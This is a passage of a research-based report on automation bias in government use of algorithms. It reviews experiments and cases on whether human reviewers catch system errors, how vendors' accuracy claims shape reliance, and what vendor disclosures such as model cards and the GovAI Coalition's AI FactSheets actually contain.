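The aid still improved performance overall. But a student who simply obeyed it would have handled 88 events correctly, so the students' own monitoring added less than one event in 100. They corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors and missed about 5 of the 88 events it had announced correctly. The same arithmetic applies to any human review:

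change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *r*

Here *a* is the share of cases the system gets right, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. In the experiment, *a* was 0.88, *c* was 0.47 and *r* was 0.056, so review raised accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. With the same *c* and *r*, reviewing a system that was right 99% of the time would lower accuracy by about 5 points, though in practice those rates would probably change. Human review therefore does not automatically make a good system more accurate, although catching one disastrous error can be worth several small mistakes.

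The students relied on the aid when it was wrong even though, on average, they underrated its accuracy. It was right about 94% of the time both in announcing events and in the instructions it gave, but they estimated about 81% and 82%. No seller had exaggerated the aid's abilities, and the researchers had warned the students about it, so over-reliance does not require an inflated claim. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but they reported this feeling afterwards and may have been explaining their own mistakes.

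In a second experiment, Skitka tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced errors. Telling students in training that they must verify the instructions did not clearly help. Training that described both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. Clearview's disclaimer that its results are not reliable identifications is closer to the "Verify" label than to this training.

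Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they could have checked five other indicators to see whether there was a fire. Afterwards they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. That comparison was made after the experiment, so these pilots may just have been more careful people. Pilots in the study also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. An official may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having checked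 the other evidence.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute such failures to limited attention. When an operator has several tasks, the manual ones compete with monitoring the automated one, so the operator looks at the underlying data less often, or looks without taking it in. By this explanation, a caseworker who is neither lazy nor particularly trusting can still miss an error while dividing attention between the system's output, the next file and the telephone. It also suggests that an agency can't fix the problem by telling staff to be careful while giving them more work.

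### Deference to computers and deference to advice

People may follow a computer's bad advice because it comes from a computer, or because they tend to follow advice from anyone. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this with decisions about teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

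In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence. Reviewers who behave this way may correct errors about some groups but not about others.

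The participants in both experiments were ordinary citizens. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they also found no selective adherence. They ran this test soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a similar test from before the scandal.

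In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found a similar pattern in face matching. They asked volunteers to rate how alike two faces were, sometimes after seeing an earlier decision about whether the faces matched. That decision influenced the ratings by about the same amount whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. It changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. A detective who sees the software's decision may therefore compare the faces carefully and still be too ready to agree with it.

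Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the advice came from the AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background in it, and fell to 16% among those with the strongest. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow it than none. However, changing an answer was often the right thing to do, so these rates do not measure overtrust, and the participants were not officials.

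In 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and university-educated. It estimates that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the survey respondents about 18%. Neither group was significantly more likely to change its answer for an AI than for a human analyst.

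The cadets' military and AI training might explain their better result, but so might other differences between the groups. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart, and more of the cadets studied science or engineering.

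Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates undertrust. The AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 702 people playing five easier rounds would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to include nearly every such round, even those in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

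### Officials who have their own view of the case

Police officers have experience that survey participants lack. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch officers up to three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspect, and a mock AI system recommended one. Interviews with other officers had shown which place police would normally choose. For the robbery, they would choose the place near the motorway, because cash machine robbers usually escape in fast cars.

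Officers trusted the AI more when it recommended the place they would expect. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 5.3 for expected advice and between 4.7 and 5.0 for unexpected advice. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes) rather than automation bias.

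That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The difference in trust was small, and officers still rated the unexpected advice above the midpoint of the scale. Neither location was right or wrong, so the experiment could not measure how often officers caught an error. The officers had also never used the system before, whereas pilots, among whom researchers have often found automation bias, have used reliable automation for years. But the result does suggest a weakness in human review. If police wrongly believe that a neighbourhood is dangerous, and software trained on their records reproduces that error, an officer who checks its advice against their own judgement will find that the two match.

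Explaining the AI's advice did not solve this. Giving some of the Dutch officers a short reason for each recommendation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, had no significant effect on their trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of predictive policing on retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and images increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. A vendor that adds explanations may therefore make its product more persuasive without helping users find its mistakes.

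A fault in a child welfare scoring system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers rare evidence of how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. In August 2016 the county began giving hotline workers a score from 1 to 20 for calls about possible abuse or neglect. The score estimated the risk to the children, and the workers decided whether to send an investigator. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. Some of the model's input data was wrong, often because a database query wrongly returned zero, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low.

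*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers had clearly used the tool, investigating 71% of the calls that would have required a supervisor's approval to dismiss, up from 58% before it arrived. But they did not rely on it alone. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgement, as investigators found that more than half of the families whose score should have been higher needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

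The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, not much below the 66% for all calls with that mark. Some of these families may have needed a visit because of what the caller said. The difference may also reflect the workers' job, since missing an abused child is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit.

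De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons why the review worked as well as it did. Workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and new staff trained with the score might not do as well. Most of the errors were small. A "correct" score here means only the one the model should have produced. The workers seem to have overridden individual scores without discovering the fault that caused the errors. The researchers suggest workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the data it was using.

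Overriding a system can also introduce unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges worsened racial disparities by overriding low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, judges tended to follow recommended sentences for violent crimes when a clerical mistake had made them too short, but corrected the errors that would have harmed defendants by discounting sentences that a mistake had made too long. A rule that a human makes the final decision allows both the overrides that correct errors and those that worsen disparities.

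### What makes deference likelier

Time pressure and difficult tasks tend to increase reliance on automated advice. In the aircraft experiment, people in the harder rounds had less time and saw less of each aircraft, and they were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after the AI's advice. But stress does not always have this effect. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down.

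A system that rarely fails can be harder to supervise than one that often does. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who checks 500 outputs and finds no errors has reason to check the next one less carefully. That is reasonable if all errors are equally serious, but not if an error in the next output would send an innocent person to jail.

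Cases that a system wrongly leaves unflagged are even harder to catch. The hypothetical fraud detector from the first section left 9,415 claims unflagged, and only ten of them were fraudulent. A caseworker would have to examine about 940 of those claims for each fraud found. Few agencies would pay for that, so review usually covers only the flagged cases.

Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system, because without it even a careful reviewer may have no way to find an error. Allegheny's workers could listen to the caller, but Michigan's examiners had to apply the same rules as MiDAS, so their agreement with it added little. Independent information is not enough by itself, though, since many of the students ignored their gauges.

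Blame gives officials a reason to follow a system they do not trust. Suppose an official thinks the advice has a probability *p* of being right. Let *F* be the personal cost of following it when it is wrong, and *O* the cost of overriding it when it is right. If the official cares only about avoiding blame, following is the safer choice when:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *O*)

If wrongly following automated advice and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, an official trying to avoid blame should follow the advice only when it is more likely right than wrong. But if wrongly overriding it brings, say, nine times as much blame, following is safer whenever the advice has more than a 10% chance of being right. A caseworker might be in this position if they can say "the computer flagged it" after a wrongful investigation but have no such defence after ignoring a flag.

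An agency can also build deference into its procedures by requiring a manager's approval only when staff disagree with the automated advice, as a consulting firm proposed in Michigan. Allegheny did this for its highest scores, and workers still declined to investigate about a third of those calls, so the extra step does not always stop staff from disagreeing. Horowitz and Kahn describe a military example, two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft, killing three people. An error in an automated aid triggered the accidents, but established practice had also favoured the automated settings. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, says that automation bias has contributed to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. However, a crew that follows its orders may not be biased, and training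 it to be sceptical would not change those orders.

### The school in Minab

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that helps commanders find and choose targets. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

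The conditions for over-reliance were present. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although many teams may have worked at once. If officers checked a target against the same outdated intelligence that the system used, their review could not have caught the error. But without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell what the system recommended, what the officers saw or who ignored the warnings. The outdated intelligence could also have led to the same strike without any AI.

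### Does human oversight make flawed systems acceptable?

Governments often try to prevent bad automated decisions by requiring a person to review them, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They miss errors, and when they override a system they may replace good advice with worse judgement.

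Green's second argument is that the promise of human oversight can make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. A council that would never let software decide whom to arrest may approve the same software once it hears that an officer will check every match. If the check fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the officer, who neither chose the product nor set the workload. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office blamed the officer after Robert Dillon's arrest. That may be fair in this case, but an agency could say the same after every wrongful arrest without showing that officers can tell correct matches from false ones.

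He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could examine the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead. He does not conclude that agencies should let the software decide alone.

Allegheny County's experience is the strongest evidence against Green's pessimism about reviewers. If the county had acted on the tool's faulty scores without human review, some children at risk would have gone without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should let staff override the tool and design systems that help them find its mistakes. The simulator experiments don't refute this, because results from students who had just learned an artificial task are weak evidence about experienced hotline workers.

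Green's demand for evidence still stands despite this reply. Human review worked in Allegheny under particular conditions, and a vendor cannot assume that it would work as well for a detective comparing two blurred faces. The county also learned how well its staff performed only because of an accidental fault, which it chose to disclose. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common but rarely disclosed.

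An agency could test its reviewers before an accident happens by mixing cases with known answers into their normal workload. Some of these cases would contain realistic errors and others correct outputs, and the agency would count how many of each the reviewers accept. Axon's software can already plant errors in draft reports, but a useful test would need errors like those the system really makes, at close to their real frequency, and reviewers handling their usual caseload.

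## Does being told that a system is accurate make people rely on it more?

A vendor's accuracy figure may contribute to officials' impression of a system before they check any of its output. In experiments, people who were told that a model was highly accurate followed its predictions more often than people who were given a low figure or none, although the predictions were the same. The effect shrank once people saw how well the model performed. Officials often cannot see how well a system performs, so a vendor's claim may influence them for longer.

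### Speed dates and stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ran the most direct tests in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). People recruited online made 40 predictions about whether someone on a speed date would want to see their date again. Each time, they saw a model's prediction after making their own and could then change their answer. After the first 20 predictions, a screen showed how often the participant and the model had been right.

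The main measure of reliance was how often participants gave way when they disagreed with the model:

switch fraction = disagreements in which the participant adopted the model's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. These figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. They used dates for which all four models made the same predictions.

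Before the halfway screen, participants told the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. That share fell to 1.4% after the screen showed that the model had been right 80% of the time. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, but the bonus had no detectable effect on reliance.

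Two more experiments varied the accuracy that participants saw.

| Participants | Average group size | Stated accuracy | Accuracy seen halfway | Did the stated figure still matter afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | about 200 | none, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less |
| 757 | about 190 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Only for those who saw 100% |
| 1,042 | about 170 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes |

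After participants saw the model get only 55% right, whether they had been told it was 60% or 90% accurate no longer made a detectable difference to how much they relied on it, but whether they had been told 50% or 90% did. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the two claims made the effect easier to detect.

People did not always rely less on a model that fell short of its claimed accuracy. Participants who were told the model was 95% accurate and then saw it achieve 80% agreed with it more often in the second half than in the first. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model's accuracy, and the researchers think that people mostly compared its performance with their own. The exception was the group that was told 90% and saw 55%, where even participants who had done worse than the model did not start to follow it significantly more. Users may therefore keep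 relying on a product whose seller somewhat exaggerated its accuracy, if it still performs better than they do.

Nearly everyone in the first experiment would have scored higher by copying the model, so the extra reliance did no harm. A claim is harmful when it leads people to follow output that is worse than their own judgement or the other evidence they have. For example, a caseworker might stop payments because of a fraud flag that is usually wrong.

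### What people expect from AI anyway

Telling people how accurate a system is does not always change how much they rely on it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that when people were trying to spot deceptive text, stating any accuracy, even 50%, raised their trust in the machine's predictions. But a later experiment on a similar task, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), found no significant increase in trust from an accuracy statement and guidelines. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. Seeing its answers raised their own accuracy from 37% to only 50%, so many of them probably rejected good advice.

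People may already have some trust in an AI system before its seller says anything about it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen. Participants were told that an AI would adjust the pace to their stress levels, but there was no AI. Some read that the system was reliable and had improved other people's performance, while others read that it was unreliable and had made people do worse.

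Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants on average put their score at about 142 of 200 letters with the AI and 130 without it. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% when they thought the AI was on and 89.4% when they thought it was off. The estimates may overstate how strongly participants believed in the AI, since only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in it.

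Higher expectations do not necessarily change what people do. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) told 28 students that an ordinary computer mouse was "AI-assisted". The students expected to perform better with it, but the label did not measurably change their speed, accuracy or ratings of the mouse. A study this small could have missed a modest effect. However, von Felten and colleagues also cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed people's perceptions of it but not how much they followed its advice.

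A description can influence users more when they find it hard to tell whether the product works. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and other researchers had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that the researchers first told each participant that the chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed it, and this group rated the chatbot's advice more highly than the others did. Only 44% of those told it was manipulative believed it.

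Participants who thought the chatbot cared also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly, which seemed to confirm the description. MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* reports that the description had a stronger effect with the more sophisticated of the study's two chatbots. A general assistant such as Copilot might similarly respond to the way an officer phrases a question, whereas a fraud score would not change with a caseworker's mood. The researchers warn that such descriptions could lead people to follow bad advice, although high ratings alone do not show that anyone would.

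### From a percentage to a sales pitch

These experiments show that a claim can change how much people rely on a system, but they provide little evidence of how much a vendor's claims change reliance in a public agency. Most participants were members of the public or students. Those in the speed-dating studies earned $1.50 plus any bonus, and their mistakes hurt nobody. Yin and colleagues caution that stakes might matter more when they are much higher, as in medicine.

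Participants in those studies also saw only a percentage, given by researchers, while a vendor can add demonstrations, testimonials and training. A sales pitch might persuade officials more than a percentage does, or it might persuade them less because they know the vendor wants to make a sale. None of these experiments tested how procurement staff, police or caseworkers respond to a vendor's claims about a tool for their own work.

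An agency could test this without buying anything. It would show one group of caseworkers the vendor's brochure and another a neutral description, then give both groups the same flags on old cases with known outcomes. If the brochure raised the share of wrong flags that caseworkers accepted from 50% to 60%, about 390 independent judgements of wrong flags per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The agency would need somewhat more if each caseworker judged several flags, because those judgements would not be independent. It should also count how many correct flags each group accepted, because a brochure that raised both rates equally would not have made staff any better at telling correct flags from wrong ones.

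Testing how accuracy claims affect buyers would require a separate experiment. One official convinced by such a claim can buy a system for thousands of colleagues who never hear the claim. Those colleagues' reliance on the system would depend more on their training and workload than on the claim.

### What happens when people see errors

Seeing a system make mistakes can reduce people's trust in it, sometimes too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast the success of business school applicants from their applications. Before some forecasts, participants chose whether their own estimates or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was the better choice. In the first study, its forecasts were worth an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for participants' own.

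People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their average confidence in it was 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts. Watching human forecasters make larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose them. The result held when participants forecast how US states ranked for airline passengers, a task on which the model's errors were about half as large as theirs. Across the five studies, people who saw both the model's and the human forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

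This seems to contradict the speed-dating result, in which people relied more on the model after seeing that it was right 80% of the time. One possible reason is that the speed-dating participants saw a single score comparing them with the model, while the forecasters saw the size of each error, one case at a time. The speed-dating participants could also accept or reject each answer, but the forecasters had to rely on the model completely or not at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

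People also notice some kinds of error more than others. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. One version mostly gave false alarms, and the other mostly missed real requests. Both were right on 10 of 20 emails. After handling the emails, users of the first version estimated its accuracy at about 71%, and users of the second estimated about 58%.

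The researchers think that the false alarms seemed less serious because users could ignore them, whereas a missed request meant extra work. A wrong fraud flag may seem similarly minor to a caseworker who passes it on with one click, since most of the harm falls on the claimant. That caseworker could overrate a system that produces many false positives, even after months of use.

### Why officials may never see the errors

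Operators can learn from experience that a claim is inflated only if they find out which outputs were wrong. Participants in the speed-dating study saw their results after 20 predictions. But an official who wrongly stops a payment may never learn of the mistake, because the claimant gives up or appeals to another office.

Suppose a caseworker acts on 200 fraud flags a year without investigating them. One in ten of the wrongly flagged people appeals and wins, and the caseworker learns of a quarter of those appeals. The table compares the hypothetical fraud detector from the first section, whose flags are right about 15% of the time, with a much better one.

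| | Poor system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 15% | 80% |
| Wrong flags in a year | 170 | 40 |
| Successful appeals | 17 | 4 |
| Errors the caseworker hears about | about 4 | 1 |
| Precision if silence counts as success | 98% | 99.5% |

Write *p* for the system's precision, *a* for the share of wrong flags that people successfully challenge and *h* for the share of those challenges that the operator hears about. Then:

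apparent precision = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *a* × *h*

The caseworker's experience would seem to confirm the 95% figure in the brochure, and three extra complaints a year would hardly reveal that one system was far worse than the other. The mistake is to count every case without a complaint as a success, as the audit behind ShotSpotter's 97% figure did. A caseworker who investigated every flag would soon discover the problem.

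Rare use can also keep people from seeing a system's errors. If one face match in ten is wrong and a detective acts on six a year, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all six will be right. About half of such detectives would therefore see no errors that year, even if they always found out whether a match was right.

Quick feedback can help officials judge a system's accuracy, although the examples here only illustrate this reasoning and don't measure what officials learn. Police in Roseville, California, could check each licence plate alert against a photograph, and the cameras repeated some of their mistakes. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) notes that people find it easier to judge a system's accuracy when its errors are consistent. Officers who ignored crime forecasts could also compare the forecasts with their own knowledge of the area.

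### Do warnings, scores and practice help?

Warnings have a limited effect, partly because people do not read or believe them. Kloft and colleagues repeated the first part of their experiment online, giving all 90 participants the negative description. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. These participants no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but they still expected to be faster.

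An exact figure can also fail to correct expectations. In the first study by Kocielnik and colleagues, people who saw a dial showing that an email assistant was 50% accurate still expected it to be right about 68% of the time, while people prepared in other ways expected 79%. In the second study, showing people the dial, examples or a control for the system's sensitivity made them more accepting of the version that missed requests, but did not improve how well they handled the emails. An honest warning can therefore help a vendor keep its customers without helping them catch errors.

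Stating accuracy as a frequency may reduce overtrust. In the 2018 deception study, explaining accuracy this way reduced people's trust in the machine, and a stated accuracy of 50% then had almost the same effect as no figure. For the hypothetical fraud detector, the frequency statement would be "about 85 of every 100 people this system flags are innocent", which a caseworker would find harder to misread than "95% accurate".

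Confidence scores give operators information about each case instead of the whole system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance. Lower reliance is an improvement only if most of the additional outputs people reject are wrong. The score must also mean what it appears to mean, which a face similarity score does not.

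*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and its incorrect answers. People over-relied less when explanations cited sources or when wrong explanations contained inconsistencies. This suggests that a report-writing tool should link each sentence to the recording so that officers can check it.

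Practice with errors can make people more cautious without making their trust more accurate. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than people who only watched it, whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. In Skitka's flight simulator, training about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

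Yin and colleagues suggest having people make their own predictions before they use a model, so they learn how good they are at the task. An agency could do this with old cases whose outcomes it knows, then show staff how they and the system performed. Twenty flags would usually be enough to identify a very poor system, since about 3 would be right at 15% precision and 16 at 80%. Staff would also need results from a much larger sample, because 80% and 90% precision differ by only two correct flags in 20 on average, too few to tell them apart reliably.

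## Do vendor disclosures give buyers what they need to judge a system?

A vendor disclosure is a document in which a seller describes a system's purpose, data, testing and limits. The disclosures that researchers have examined usually explain what a product is for but often leave out how well it works. Buyers could use that evidence before they sign, because few agencies can test a product on thousands of their own cases, and the vendor may already have tested it on someone else's. Laws and policies that require disclosure have so far produced few documents, and New York's hiring law doesn't require disclosure of accuracy.

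### Model cards and fact sheets

Two proposals from 2018 shaped most later AI disclosures. In one of them, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that developers released trained models with very little information about their performance or suitable uses. They proposed that each model come with a short document, the model card. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections: basic details of the model, its intended use, the training data, the test data, the measures of performance, the "factors" that might affect performance, the "quantitative analyses" that give the results, ethical questions, and any warnings or advice for users.

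Developers should also use the intended use section to name out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended ones, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). A face search company could state there that its candidate lists provide leads and do not identify anyone. "Factors" are the groups and conditions that might affect performance, such as skin colour or lighting. The quantitative analyses give results for each factor and for combinations of them, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Clearview's 2024 algorithm, for instance, did far worse on profile photographs than on frontal ones.

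*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a fact sheet for AI services, modeled on the declarations that suppliers in other industries issue, often voluntarily, about a product's origins and testing. It would cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. It would describe the whole service that a customer buys, not just one trained model as a model card does. This matters for a product like ShotSpotter, whose accuracy depends on human reviewers as well as software.

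Developers can fill in a model card, a document describing an AI model, without providing much evidence. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the completed evaluation sections it examined, 37.8% described the test data and 26.9% presented results. Many of those developers were giving their models away, so the figures don't measure what companies tell government buyers.

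### What a useful disclosure looks like

The hypothetical fraud detector from the first section shows how much the wording matters. Both of these invented disclosures describe the same product.

| | Useless | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Helps agencies fight fraud" | Selects claims for a caseworker to review; a flag is not a reason to stop a payment |
| Test data | "Extensive internal data" | 10,000 claims drawn at random from one state's 2025 files; investigators checked every claim without seeing the flags |
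| Results | "95% accurate" | Caught 90 of 100 fraudulent claims; wrongly flagged 495 of 9,900 honest ones |
| Results by group | "Fair to all claimants" | Wrongly flagged 4% of honest people who applied in English and 9% of those who applied in another language |
| Limits | "Results may vary" | Not tested on self-employed people |

The counts let a buyer work out what to expect in its own office, which the 95% figure alone does not. If 3% of the office's claims are fraudulent and the detector performs as well there as in the vendor's test, about 36% of its flags will be correct, compared with 15% in the test. The buyer can also see that, with only 100 fraudulent claims in the test, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The group results show that people who applied in another language make up a fifth of the honest claimants but 36% of those wrongly flagged, a disparity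 that is not visible in the overall false positive rate of 5%.

Even a useful disclosure can fail to prevent overtrust. The vendor may have left difficult claims out of its test, making the reported results misleading. A manager may misread the false positive rate, or the agency may have accepted a grant for the product before anyone saw the document. Disclosure therefore prevents overtrust only if it is accurate, someone at the agency can judge it, and the agency is free to refuse the product.

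### What vendors told the GovAI Coalition

The best evidence on what vendors disclose to governments concerns the AI FactSheet, the questionnaire that vendors often declined to complete for the cities in the Johnson study. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the questionnaire's 23 open-ended questions. More than 600 public bodies have since joined the coalition. It keeps a searchable public registry of completed sheets, and a vendor that wants to join must submit one. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the vendor has answered the questions and leave each government to judge the answers.

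For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials. They scored the sheets on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, where 1 meant little or no relevant disclosure, 2 meant partial disclosure and 3 meant substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored the answers separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

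Vendors did best at describing what their products were for and where they should be used, with 16 of the 39 sheets earning the top score. Many clearly described a task, such as processing building permits or detecting urban blight. On training data, 22 sheets received the lowest score, ten received a 2 and seven a 3. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Another wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Even answers with middling scores rarely explained where the records came from, so a city could not tell whether the data resembled its own population.

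Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure such as word error rate but gave no number. Other sheets gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, which would have let buyers compare products. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports, which, as with Draft One, does not show whether the reports are accurate.

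The scores measure how much vendors disclosed. The researchers did not test whether the disclosures were true, so a detailed but misleading answer could score well. If SoundThinking disclosed its 97% accuracy figure with a description of the Edgeworth audit, it would give buyers more to examine than most vendors in the study did, but the figure would still count alerts as correct when nobody had complained.

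The sample is also limited because all these vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, and companies that stay away may well disclose less. The vendors the researchers interviewed had no more than 200 employees and sold products such as chatbots for residents and tools for assessing bids. Large vendors that sell to police might have more test results to share, or they might have more lawyers who advise against sharing them.

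### Why vendors leave things out

The vendors gave Kuehnert and colleagues several reasons for their caution about disclosure. One vendor said that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor could use public records law to obtain whatever the company wrote. Another vendor did not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many companies also build their products on a model such as GPT-4 from a larger developer, and cannot find out what data it was trained on.

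These reasons do less to explain why test results are missing, because a company that knows nothing about GPT-4's training data can still ask its own chatbot 500 questions about city services and count the wrong answers.

A better explanation is that the sheets also serve as advertisements. Because the registry is public, a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, and another wanted more room to show how its product differed from the competition. A vendor that admits to a 5% error rate may look worse than a rival that leaves the box empty, so answering honestly is a commercial risk until every vendor has to answer.

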